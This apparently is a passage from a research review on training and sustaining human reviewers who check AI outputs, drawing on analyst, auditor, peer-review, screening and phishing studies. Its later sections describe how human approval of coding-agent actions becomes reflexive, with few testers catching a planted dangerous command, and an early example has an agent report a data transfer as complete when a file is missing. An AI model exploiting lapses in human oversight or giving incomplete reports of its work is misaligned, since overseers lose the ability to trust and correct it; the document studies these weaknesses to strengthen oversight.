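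A likely reason is that generated faces share visible flaws that people can learn to notice, even if they can't describe them, whereas a false headline may look just like a true one. Subtle errors in model outputs are more like false headlines. Showing reviewers hundreds of lease summaries and marking each one right or wrong would probably teach them little, because they can't tell from a summary alone whether the notice period it gives is correct. If they also had the lease, they could practise finding the relevant clause and comparing it with the summary, and they could learn from the feedback whether they had checked properly.

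## Training of intelligence analysts, auditors and peer reviewers

Some professions have tried for decades to teach their members to withhold judgment. Intelligence analysts learn to keep rival explanations open, and auditors learn to require evidence before they believe a client. Scientific journals rely on peer reviewers to find flaws in manuscripts, even well-written ones. Unlike most participants in the debiasing and inoculation trials, these people judge other people's claims as part of their work. Researchers have tested some of their training in randomised experiments. In one, they planted errors in manuscripts and counted how many the reviewers found.

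### Keeping explanations open

The best-known case for suspending judgment in intelligence work is *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), by Richards Heuer of the CIA. Heuer draws on an experiment in which people watched a blurred picture, such as one of a fire hydrant, slowly come into focus. Those who started with a blurrier picture, or looked at the blur for longer, needed a sharper image to recognise it. Heuer's explanation is that they formed a guess from the blur, grew more confident in it, and fitted each new detail into it until the contradiction became obvious. Overturning an impression therefore takes much more information than forming one.

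Intelligence analysts see a problem early, when the evidence is thin, and then receive more evidence in small pieces, none of which is enough to change their minds. Customers want an interpretation most in the two or three days after an event. Once analysts have put a view in writing, they and their agency both have an interest in defending it. Heuer therefore suggests that analysts suspend judgment for as long as possible while information is still arriving. He considers preconceptions unavoidable and asks analysts to state their assumptions so that other people can challenge them.

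The comparison with reviewing AI outputs is imperfect because a lease summary is clear from the start and the accountant can see all the evidence at once by opening the lease. However, reading the summary first may still affect how the accountant interprets an ambiguous clause.

Heuer turned his advice into a procedure, which he sets out in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (ACH for short). It has eight steps:

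1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who have different points of view.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis, including anything that ought to be there and isn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and mark whether it fits each hypothesis.
4. Reconsider the hypotheses, and delete evidence that doesn't help to choose between them.
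5. Try to disprove each hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely.
6. Ask how the conclusion would change if a few crucial pieces of evidence were wrong.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the less likely ones.
8. Name future events that would suggest the conclusion is wrong.

Suppose the developer applies ACH to the coding agent's report that the transfer of customer records ran and the tests passed.

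| Evidence | All records moved | A source file was missing | All files were there, but some records failed to load |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports that the transfer ran | + | + | + |
| The agent reports that the tests passed | + | + | + |
| The database's own log shows no failed records | + | + | − |
| The source folder holds 11 files, but the plan lists 12 | − | + | − |

The agent's two statements fit every hypothesis, so the developer deletes them. Heuer compares such evidence to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness they have. The log and the file count help to choose between the hypotheses, and the developer had to look outside the report to find them. Only the missing-file hypothesis has no evidence against it.

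ACH also gives some protection against omission errors. Heuer tells analysts to ask what they should expect to see if a hypothesis were true, which could lead the developer to count the files even though nothing in the report looks wrong. He also tells them not to drop a hypothesis just because nothing supports it yet. His example is deception, since a competent deceiver leaves little evidence.

But counting the minuses can mislead, because the count ignores how common each explanation is. Suppose that 19 transfers in 20 are complete and the other one has a missing file. A transfer finishes sooner than expected, which happens with 20% of complete transfers and 80% of those with a missing file. The developer marks this as evidence against a complete transfer, so the missing file comes out on top. Yet the chance that a file is missing is only

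(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.17

A 17% chance is a good reason to count the files, but a developer who sent the work back without counting them would be wrong about five times out of six. Heuer warns that the count in the matrix gives only a rough ranking and that the analyst still has to decide.

### Do analysts trained in ACH judge better?

Official handbooks for American and British analysts recommend the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), but little research has tested whether it works. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reviews a few earlier tests, most with fewer than 30 participants. In one, by Lehner and colleagues, ACH reduced confirmation bias only among people with no experience of analysis, partly because the experienced participants were less biased to begin with.

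Dhami and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 50 analysts from a British intelligence organisation, who had an average of 14 months in the job. Half of them, chosen at random, first took a half-day course in ACH. Everyone then had to work out which of four fictitious tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a particular language, were in each tribe. If the characteristics are independent, the most likely tribe is the Conda, with a 46% chance.

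| | Trained in ACH | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Considered which evidence was most useful for choosing | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested how much the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

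(Some rows leave out untrained analysts whose notes didn't contain the necessary information.)

The course made analysts do more of what careful thinkers are supposed to do, but they chose the right tribe about as often as the others did. That was not much better than the 25% expected from guessing.

After the task, the analysts also gave a probability for each of the four tribes. These should add up to 100%, but the total averaged 154% among untrained analysts and 177% among trained ones. The probabilities were wrong by an average of 21 percentage points among untrained analysts and 26 among trained ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Random numbers would have been wrong by 33 points.

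Trained analysts' ratings of how useful each characteristic was had an average correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, against 0.17 for the other analysts. But the trained analysts who rated the evidence well judged the tribes no more accurately than those who rated it badly.

The scoring may partly explain this. ACH has no step for using population shares, and the version taught in the course reduces exact percentages to a five-point scale. Perhaps as a result, 20 of the 25 trained analysts had at least two tribes tied, compared with 3 of the 16 untrained analysts.

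Only five trained analysts ranked the tribes by the evidence against them, as ACH requires, and most of the others added up the evidence on both sides. The experiment is therefore a better test of the course than of the method. But an employer would also be relying on a course to teach ACH, and Dhami and colleagues cite another study in which army intelligence officers resisted using it even after training and repeated instructions.

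A better defence of ACH is that the task left little room for suspended judgment to help. Dhami and colleagues named the four tribes, so nobody had to think of a possibility that others might overlook. The evidence arrived all at once, so there was no early impression to resist. Even the untrained analysts were told to consider all four tribes and explain why they rejected three. Dhami and colleagues argue that ACH should do worse on real problems, which are messier. That seems right for weighing evidence, but less clearly so for thinking of explanations.

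Correcting the analysts' arithmetic helped more than training them. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, the average error fell from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9. A company could do the same with reviewers' probability estimates, although averaging wouldn't remove a mistake that most reviewers shared.

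### An hour of training for forecasters

A much shorter course improved people's judgments about world events. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on four forecasting tournaments held between 2011 and 2015 and funded by American intelligence. Volunteers estimated the chances of events such as a Russian missile test before a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to a course of less than an hour or to no course.

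Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, for which lower is better. For a yes-or-no question, it is

(probability given to yes − 1 if yes happened, or 0 if not)² + (probability given to no − 1 if no happened, or 0 if not)²

Someone who gives a 70% chance to an event that then happens scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.5, and a forecast that is certain and wrong scores 2.

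Trained forecasters scored between 6% and 12% better than untrained forecasters in each of the four years. In the first year, they averaged 0.38 and untrained forecasters averaged 0.42 (lower is better). Each tournament lasted about nine months, and the trained forecasters still had an advantage at the end. Both groups could see their own scores, so feedback alone doesn't explain the difference.

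The training also improved resolution, which is how well a person's probabilities separate events that happen from events that don't. Resolution is close to discrimination, so the training did more than make people cautious.

One of the main lessons was to start from a comparison class. For example, before judging whether a ceasefire will last, a forecaster finds out how often similar ceasefires have lasted. For many of their forecasts in the fourth year, trained forecasters reported which lessons they had used, and using comparison classes was the only one associated with significantly better accuracy. This is a correlation, and people may have used comparison classes mostly on easier questions.

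In the first year, another group learned to question their assumptions and consider best and worst cases, much as intelligence analysts already did. They improved by 11%, compared with 10% for those who learned about probability. Advice to question assumptions can therefore help, which makes it more likely that the problem with ACH is its scoring.

Forecasters who revised their forecasts more often were more accurate, and in two of the four years, more frequent revision seemed to explain part of the benefit of training. In the third year, trained forecasters made an average of 4.3 forecasts per question, compared with 1.9 for untrained forecasters. But each revision also let people use the latest news, which may matter more than the habit of returning to a question.

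The forecasters were an unusual group. The researchers recruited them through professional societies, alumni associations, blogs and word of mouth, and in the last two years of the study, two-thirds had some graduate education. They spent roughly four hours a week on the task for at most $250 in gift certificates, and the analysis covers only those who attempted more than 30 questions in a year. Because volunteers were randomly assigned to training, the comparison between trained and untrained volunteers is fair unless the course affected who kept going. But less enthusiastic people might not benefit as much. Among newcomers alone, the gains in the last three years were 10%, 3% and 7%, and each on its own could be due to chance.

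Forecasters also can't verify their answers, because the events haven't happened yet. Comparison classes would mainly help a reviewer decide what to check. For the accountant, the summaries of leases with amendments are a comparison class, and their error rate is a better guide to whether the next one is accurate than its confident tone.

### Skepticism as a trait of auditors

Auditors can't settle for an estimate when the evidence is available. Auditing standards call for professional skepticism, and Hurtt (2010) developed a 30-item questionnaire to measure it in individuals. Koch, Koehler and Yankova (2016), in *Professional Skepticism and Auditor Judgment*, describe the six traits it covers: a questioning mind, suspension of judgment, search for knowledge, interpersonal understanding, autonomy and self-esteem. Suspension of judgment here means tending to put off belief and action until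 there is enough persuasive evidence. A reviewer would also need the search for knowledge, because someone can suspend judgment without looking for evidence.

Hurtt tested whether the questionnaire gives reliable scores, but not whether the scores predict how auditors judge. Later results are mixed. Koch and colleagues cite one study in which skepticism had no effect on auditors' estimates of fraud risk, and another in which it affected how auditors assessed managers' explanations, but only where the risk was low.

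Koch and colleagues then ran two experiments with a total of 253 experienced auditors in Germany, who judged whether a company could stay in business. The researchers varied the order of the good and bad news to measure recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes last. This bias can arise if people revise their opinion after each item and react more strongly to items that contradict it. Suppose an auditor starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 and moves halfway towards 100 after good news and halfway towards 0 after bad news. Good news followed by bad moves the auditor to 75 and then 37.5, while the same news in reverse order leads to 25 and then 62.5.

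Auditors showed this bias in both experiments. When they gave an opinion after every item, those who scored higher on the three evidence-related traits, including suspension of judgment, showed less of it. When auditors saw all the evidence before giving an opinion, the more skeptical ones put in more effort, which also reduced the bias.

These results give some support to the idea that suspending judgment helps, but Koch and colleagues measured a trait and didn't try to teach it. People who score high on it may also be more able or more conscientious. The results also don't separate suspension of judgment from the other two evidence traits.

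### Scores, prompts and practice in explaining

Some international audit firms have used Hurtt's questionnaire in training. They tell junior staff how skeptical they are and prompt those with low scores to be more skeptical. Saiewitz, Dodgson and Doxey tested the feedback and the prompt, separately and together, in *Examining the Impact of Audit Firms’ Use of Trait Skepticism Feedback*. Participants filled in the questionnaire and a week later examined two simulated confirmation exceptions. Auditors often ask a client's customers directly how much they owe, and an exception is a reply that doesn't match the client's books. Asking customers is verification in the strict sense, because the reply doesn't come from the client.

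The full package led participants to take more skeptical action and judge more accurately. One part, receiving a score, increased skeptical action without improving accuracy, so it only added work. Another part, the prompt, improved accuracy without increasing skeptical action. The questionnaire scores didn't predict how skeptically people behaved, so the scores that firms gave staff may also have misled them about their own skepticism.

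An employer who tested only the package would have kept the scores, and one who counted only skeptical actions would also have dropped the prompt, which was the useful part. But each participant judged only two exceptions, too few to support a general claim about prompts. In Skitka's simulator, the word "Verify" had no effect, but her students had to look for a discrepancy while flying, whereas Saiewitz and colleagues' participants had a known one in front of them.

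A discrepancy still needs an explanation. The accountant may be too quick to attribute a wrong notice period to an amendment. In *Training auditors to perform analytical procedures using metacognitive skills* (2015), Plumlee, Rixom and Rosman taught junior auditors to explain discrepancies better. One group learned to generate several explanations for unusual evidence. A second group learned to do that and then eliminate the explanations that couldn't be right. A third group received neither lesson.

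Auditors who learned to generate explanations produced more and better ones. Those who also learned to eliminate explanations produced better ones still, and were more likely to think of the correct one and choose it. A reviewer using this method on the lease would list an amendment, a separate notice period for the landlord and a mistake as possible explanations, then look for the amendment and reread the clause.

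This training resembles ACH, but it improved accuracy and the ACH course didn't. The reason may be that Plumlee and colleagues' auditors had to think of the explanations themselves, while Dhami and colleagues' analysts didn't. If so, this kind of training helps mainly when people would otherwise settle for the first explanation that occurs to them. It also begins with evidence that already looks unusual, so it could help a reviewer act properly on a discrepancy, but it won't help a reviewer who never opens the lease and so never finds one.

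### Planted errors in manuscripts

The experiment closest to a test of people who review AI outputs comes from the *BMJ*, a medical journal. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), researchers put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomised trials. They randomly assigned about 600 of the journal's reviewers, who had agreed to take part, to a full-day workshop, a self-taught package of similar exercises, or no training. Both courses explained what editors want and how to assess a randomised trial. The researchers asked everyone to review the first paper before any training.

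In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, a later analysis of the same trial, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report that reviewers found an average of only 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper.

| Average number of major errors found (of 9) | Package | Workshop | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper, 2–3 months after training | 3.14 | 2.96 | 2.13 |
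| Third paper, about six months later | 3.37 | 3.18 | 2.71 |

Training raised the share of major errors that reviewers found in the second paper from 24% to about a third, a relative increase of 40% to 50%, but trained reviewers still missed about six of the nine major errors. Trained reviewers spent an average of 117 minutes on a paper and untrained reviewers 109, a difference that could be due to chance, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a review of several trials.

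Schroter and colleagues concluded that the benefit of training was no longer apparent by the third paper. Trained reviewers found slightly more errors than before, but untrained reviewers improved by more. The gap between them fell from 1.00 to 0.66 errors for the package and from 0.83 to 0.47 for the workshop. Untrained reviewers may have learned from practice, or the errors in the third paper may have been easier to find.

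The remaining gap wasn't statistically significant once adjusted for reviewers' results on the first paper and the number of comparisons. *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, gives a difference of 0.55 errors (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.90) for what appears to be the same paper. The effect therefore probably shrank but may not have disappeared.

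Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. On the second paper, 92% of those who had the package and 84% of those who attended the workshop did so, compared with 76% of untrained reviewers. Rejection was the right recommendation, since every paper in the trial was full of errors. The trial included no sound papers, so it did not test whether trained reviewers would also reject more good work.

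The error counts are better evidence of skill than the rejections, because a reviewer who is merely more suspicious can't identify a particular fault in the randomisation. But the researchers didn't report how many correct passages reviewers objected to.

Reviewers may have missed fewer errors than the averages suggest, since some probably stopped looking once they had enough reasons to reject the paper. But reviewers who didn't recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. Biased randomisation was the error reviewers found most often, yet fewer than 40% of those who didn't recommend rejection noticed it, compared with over 60% of those who did.

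Reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer of its errors than those who continued (2.11 against 2.67). Schroter and colleagues suspect that some people who never used the package stopped replying, which would make it look more effective than it was. For the same reason, the package's small advantage over the workshop is weak evidence that people learn better alone.

Other trials have mostly measured editors' opinions of reviews rather than errors found. In the *BMJ* trial, the package raised those ratings by only 0.29 points on a five-point scale, less than the 0.4 that the researchers had decided would matter to an editor. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials and found no effect on ratings, although the trials disagreed and the margin of error was wide. Cochrane examined 10 trials and concluded that training may bring little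 or no improvement, but had low confidence in most of the evidence. Another journal let new reviewers discuss papers with a named mentor because, according to *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, earlier training and feedback had shown no objective benefit.

A longer course may do better. *Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course on review quality* (Rohmann, Wülk and colleagues, 2026) studied doctoral students who took a course of about 18 weeks, with 12 hours of lectures and 12 hours of workshops in which they reviewed real manuscripts alongside experienced mentors. *BMJ* editors rated the students' reviews without knowing whether they were written before or after the course. The average rating rose from 3.47 before the course to 3.83 after it, out of 5.

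The study had no control group, so some of that improvement could come from whatever else the students learned that term. The manuscripts were real, so there was also no list of errors to check the reviews against. The students' self-reported confidence in reviewing rose from 2.5 to 3.9 on a five-point scale, much more than their ratings did. Similarly, about four-fifths of the people who had either form of training in the *BMJ* trial expected their reviews to improve.

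### Teaching what to look for

Most of the training that raised accuracy gave people something specific to look for. Forecasters learned to look up how often similar events happen, *BMJ* reviewers learned how randomised trials go wrong, and Plumlee and colleagues' auditors learned to rule out explanations until one was left. Telling auditors how skeptical they are gives them nothing to look for, which may be why it led them to do more work without making better judgments.

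ACH doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because it is a very specific procedure. But most of its steps arrange evidence, and the analysts in the experiment already had all their evidence. An equivalent course for reviewers would teach them to fill in forms about an AI output without teaching them where its mistakes are likely to be. The forms would look to a manager like evidence of careful review, as the trained analysts' matrices and tests of assumptions did.

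The prompt in Saiewitz and colleagues' experiment is an exception, because it improved accuracy just by urging people to be more skeptical. Perhaps the participants already knew how to assess a confirmation exception and only needed a reason to do it. If so, a reminder could help expert reviewers who have become careless, but new raters would first need to learn how to check.

None of this training mainly taught people to leave the text and consult another source. Dhami and colleagues supplied all the evidence on paper. Many of the *BMJ* errors were methodological faults that a knowledgeable reader could recognise in the manuscript itself. Schroter and colleagues warn that reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context, and these may be closer to the subtle errors in AI outputs.

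### How a rater's work differs

These professionals had far more time than most raters. *BMJ* reviewers spent nearly two hours on a paper, and the analysts had a morning or an afternoon for one problem. The online workers in Hosking and colleagues' study probably spent less than three minutes on each pair of responses. A matrix with the analysts' 12 pieces of evidence and four hypotheses has 48 cells, so filling it in would take four minutes even at five seconds a cell. A rater could use a shorter version of this method by asking what else could be true if the answer is wrong and which source would settle it.

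Expertise is harder to teach in a short course. The *BMJ* course could focus on randomised trials because its reviewers already understood medical research and all the test papers reported such trials. A rater may see a question about pensions, then a poem, then a piece of code, and a lesson on one of them will help little with the others. A company that sorted the work by subject could give each rater a narrower and more useful course.

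Raters could get better feedback than people in these fields. Forecasters wait weeks or months to learn whether they were right. An auditor who accepts a false figure may find out years later, and an intelligence analyst may never find out. Peer reviewers may see the editor's decision and the other reviews, but these don't establish whether their own judgments were correct. A company that plants errors can show a rater the right answer, and the source that proves it, a minute after each judgment. It could do this hundreds of times in the period the *BMJ* reviewers took to review three papers.

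## Reviewing on the job: fatigue, rare errors and repeated approvals

A course can teach reviewers the habit of checking, but they must then keep it up through long days and thousands of outputs that are nearly all correct. Most training trials with language models have tested people within a few days, so they can't show whether the habit lasts. Evidence about ordinary work comes from annotation records, airport screening, fake phishing emails and the logs of coding tools.

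### Long sessions, lost sleep and heavy workloads

Attention declines over a session even in rested people with little to do. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about one jump in six in the first half-hour and about one in four after that.

Lack of sleep can make people check more, at least for one night. In an experiment with the Berlin spacecraft simulation, 32 engineering students worked one session during the day and another from 4 to 8 in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. At night they opened 97% of the readings they needed to check the diagnoses of a diagnostic aid, compared with 92% by day. The aid gave a single false diagnosis, late in the second session. Seven of the 16 students who received it during the day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who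 received it at night.

The sleepy students apparently knew they were at risk and took more care, but this required more effort and slowed their responses on a side task. They lost sleep for only one night, in a laboratory, so the result may not hold for a rater who sleeps badly for months. The daytime results are more worrying for employers. The seven rested students who followed the false diagnosis had been checking less and less during the session, and they opened only 62% of the readings relevant to that diagnosis, while the other nine opened all of them.

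Workload can be a problem even for a rested and attentive reviewer. The sleepy students could keep up their checking by neglecting a less important task, but an overloaded reviewer whose only task is to check a long queue of outputs can only cut back on the checks.

Annotation companies have the records to study all this, but they publish little. One exception, from Apple, is *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks* (Peters, Hashemi and Rae, 2023), which analysed 42,611 ratings by 751 annotators. Each rating judged how well a search result, such as a song, matched what someone had typed. Experts audited the ratings and found errors in roughly 10%.

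Peters and colleagues trained a program to predict which ratings were wrong. Given a wrong rating and a right one, it picked out the wrong one 65% to 75% of the time, depending on the product. The number of tasks the annotator had already done in the session and the length of the session both contributed to the predictions, but the annotator's past error rate and experience were among the strongest predictors.

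That doesn't show that annotators got tired. The main results don't show whether errors rose or fell during a session, and session length can help a program predict errors even if fatigue isn't the cause. For example, people who work long sessions may be more experienced.

There is even less public data on fatigue among RLHF raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that strain changes what raters prefer, and work out what would follow:

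overall share preferring A = usual share + (fraction of ratings made under strain × change in preference under strain)

Suppose raters make 20% of their ratings under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a soothing answer. The overall share of ratings favoring the soothing answer rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%. A reward model trained on these ratings would then score the soothing answer ln(0.53 ÷ 0.47), or about 0.12, higher than the other answer. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift.

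The algebra is sound, but the 20% and the 15 points are illustrations, and the paper has no data from raters. It is also more about distress from disturbing material than about tiredness, and most of the evidence it cites comes from content moderation. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited and that one of their main tests needs companies' private data. A developer could test for ordinary fatigue fairly easily by placing outputs with known errors at random points in raters' sessions and comparing how often raters catch them early and late in a session.

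### When errors are rare

Prevalence is the share of reviewed outputs that contain an error. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among pictures of other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, people learned to expect none and stopped looking sooner.

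Wolfe and colleagues (2007) reported that making targets rare mainly changed people's response bias, while their ability to tell targets from other items stayed about the same. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their last answer, so some of the misses were probably hasty button presses. An undo button in a review tool might prevent some hasty errors.

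Looking for a hammer in a picture isn't much like reading a lease summary, but Sawyer and Hancock (2018) found a similar effect with email. In *Hacking the Human*, people sorting messages were worse at catching attacks when attacks were rare.

As models improve, reviewers of AI outputs increasingly work under these conditions. Models still make many mistakes on hard tasks, but a reviewer of simple answers may see only a few errors in every hundred.

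Suppose 2% of outputs contain an error and a reviewer handles 50 a day. The reviewer will see an average of one error a day, and none on about 36% of days (0.98^50). If the reviewer checks half of the outputs, including half of those with errors, and a check reveals 60% of errors, then 25 checks a day find an average of 0.3 errors, or one error for about every 83 checks. Even a conscientious person could conclude after a week or two that checking is a waste of time.

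Some reluctance to flag is rational when errors are rare. In signal detection theory, a reviewer should flag an output if

(how many times likelier the evidence is if the output is wrong) > (correct outputs ÷ wrong outputs) × (harm of a false alarm ÷ harm of a missed error)

When 2% of outputs are wrong, there are 49 correct outputs for each wrong one. With the earlier lease figures, where a missed error costs $500 and a false alarm $50, the threshold is 49 × 0.1, or 4.9. But an accountant who only wants to be right as often as possible will ignore the costs, use a threshold of 49, and let through many doubtful summaries that the firm would want flagged.

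A good check makes the threshold almost irrelevant, because once the accountant has seen "90 days" in the lease, the evidence against "60 days" is strong enough to meet any threshold. Rarity therefore leads to missed errors mainly by making reviewers less likely to open the lease, or more likely to stop before they reach the right clause. A fixed rule about what to check should help, if reviewers still follow it after eighty checks that find nothing.

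### Planting errors in real work

Airport screeners face much rarer targets, so many airports add fake ones. Software inserts an image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. After the screener responds or fails to respond, the software displays a message that the image was a test.

An employer could do the same with AI outputs. Adding five planted errors to the 50 daily outputs would raise prevalence from 2% to about 11% (6 out of 55) and add 10% to the workload. The reviewer would find errors more often and learn immediately about any planted ones they missed. After 20 working days, the employer would have results for 100 planted errors, enough to estimate a catch rate of about 50% with a standard error of 5 percentage points. There would be only about 20 natural errors over the same period, and nobody would know how many of them the reviewer had missed.

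The tests may not need to run all day. In 2007 experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep a better threshold for reporting a target when targets then became rare and feedback stopped. A reviewer could start each morning with a short practice batch, although nobody seems to have tried this with AI outputs.

Scores on planted errors can also mislead. If reviewers learn to recognise the fakes, their scores will rise while they miss as many real errors as before. Reviewers who expect five tests a day may relax after finding the fifth. Seeing errors more often may also make reviewers quicker to flag any output, so the employer has to count false alarms too. The scores measure only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. The Berlin students who practised with missed alarms, for example,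 were no better at rejecting a false diagnosis.

Audits that target suspicious work have a related problem. Peters and colleagues could use their error-predicting program to find 80% of the errors in the music ratings by auditing about 3,000 ratings instead of 5,000. But they warn that the error rate among the audited ratings would be far higher than the true rate, and that auditors who know they are seeing the most suspicious cases may judge them too harshly. Employers still need a random sample to estimate the true rate.

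### Exam reviewers and false alerts

Duolingo, the language-learning company, uses AI to look for signs of cheating on its online English test. One program flags typing patterns that suggest a person is copying a text instead of composing one, and a professional proctor then watches the recording and decides. *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (Lee, 2026) describes how the company attached fabricated alerts to old recordings of honest test takers and mixed them into the proctors' usual work.

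The proctors accepted half of the fabricated alerts. They had consistently scored above 90% on the company's routine accuracy checks, which evidently didn't measure how they would respond to a misleading alert.

Duolingo then changed its instructions but not its software. The new guidelines told proctors that an alert was only preliminary and the decision was theirs, and required them to find independent evidence in the video before upholding an alert. This is very close to training people to suspend judgment until they have checked.

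| | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected fabricated alerts | 50% | 71% |
| Rejected genuine alerts | 9% | 13% |
| d′ | 1.34 | 1.68 |
| c | 0.67 | 0.29 |

The last two rows are calculated from the first two. Proctors became more willing to reject alerts in general, but they also seem to have become better at telling which to reject. Skitka's order to check every directive had no reliable effect, perhaps because her students were busy flying. Duolingo's proctors had time to look, and they were told what kind of evidence they needed and where to find it.

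This is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would give, because Duolingo ran the two versions one after the other and something else may have changed in between. Under the new rule, proctors still accepted 29% of the fabricated alerts about test takers who had done nothing wrong. Some proctors may have ignored the rule. Others may have followed it but mistaken innocent behaviour for cheating, since a glance or a pause can look suspicious to people who already suspect someone.

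The benefit also depends on how many alerts are false. If 50 alerts in 1,000 were false, the new instructions would spare about 10 more honest people an accusation but let about 38 more cheats through. That may be worthwhile when university admission is at stake. If reviewers made the same change when checking AI outputs that are usually right, they would send back many more good outputs for each extra error they caught.

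### Fake phishing emails

Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff fake ones and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks, which is much like planting an error for a reviewer and giving feedback if they miss it. These programmes are the closest thing to a large workplace test of training people to check before they trust.

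In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. They randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees to different kinds of lesson or to no lesson, and sent them ten fake phishing campaigns over eight months. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was only about 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. Employees who had recently taken the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

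About three-quarters of users spent a minute or less on the training page. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later fake email, but they had chosen to finish the lesson and may have been more careful to begin with. The content of the email mattered far more than the training. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy.

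An earlier 15-month study by Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun, with more than 14,000 employees of one company, found that lessons of this kind didn't make people more resistant and may even have made them more likely to click. Results were more positive in *School of Phish* (Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2009), a smaller trial with 515 people at Carnegie Mellon University. Trained people clicked on fewer fake links for at least 28 days and didn't become less willing to click on links in genuine messages. So the lesson can work without making people generally distrustful, but the larger and more recent trials suggest that it usually achieves little.

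These results probably understate what a course could do for AI reviewers. Hospital staff read email between other duties, whereas reviewers are paid to check. The hospital staff also got at most ten lessons in eight months, and only when they clicked. An employer could give a reviewer five planted errors a day. But reviewers with a long queue may also close the explanation of a missed error after a few seconds, so employers should at least record whether anyone reads the lessons.

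### Approving what a coding agent does

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file, so their users have to review many small requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work.

An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that users are careless. If only one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Approval rates for plans and permission requests also aren't directly comparable, since people can reject a sensible plan because they want something else. Testing whether users read the requests required planting a dangerous one.

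Anthropic studied 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This result is striking because a tester could see that the command was dangerous by reading it. But the study can't separate the effects of rarity, repetition and tiredness, because it had no group that saw dangerous commands often. Testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who approved everything quickly. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose, and there are no figures on how often they refused safe commands.

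Anthropic used the study to support replacing most of these requests with an automatic check, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it missed, so together they would have caught 943. A tired human reviewer apparently adds little to the automatic check, at least for dangers this obvious.

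In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They collected 11,429 reviews over about seven months and split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half.

Reviewers approved 30.1% of AI-written submissions in the earlier half and 36.8% in the later half. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% from reviewers' first tenth of reviews to their last, though the submissions hadn't become shorter. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell over the first half of 2025, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient with everyone.

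Yu and colleagues think reflexive approval explains this better than justified trust, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But a comment on a line of code is often an objection, so reviewers who find fewer faults will comment less and approve more, however carefully they read. Reviewers may also have relaxed because the code was better. All four of the main agents were updated during 2025, and the study did not measure code quality. The typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which is consistent with a growing backlog but is weak evidence of how long anyone spent reading the code.

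Experience can also change how people supervise an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

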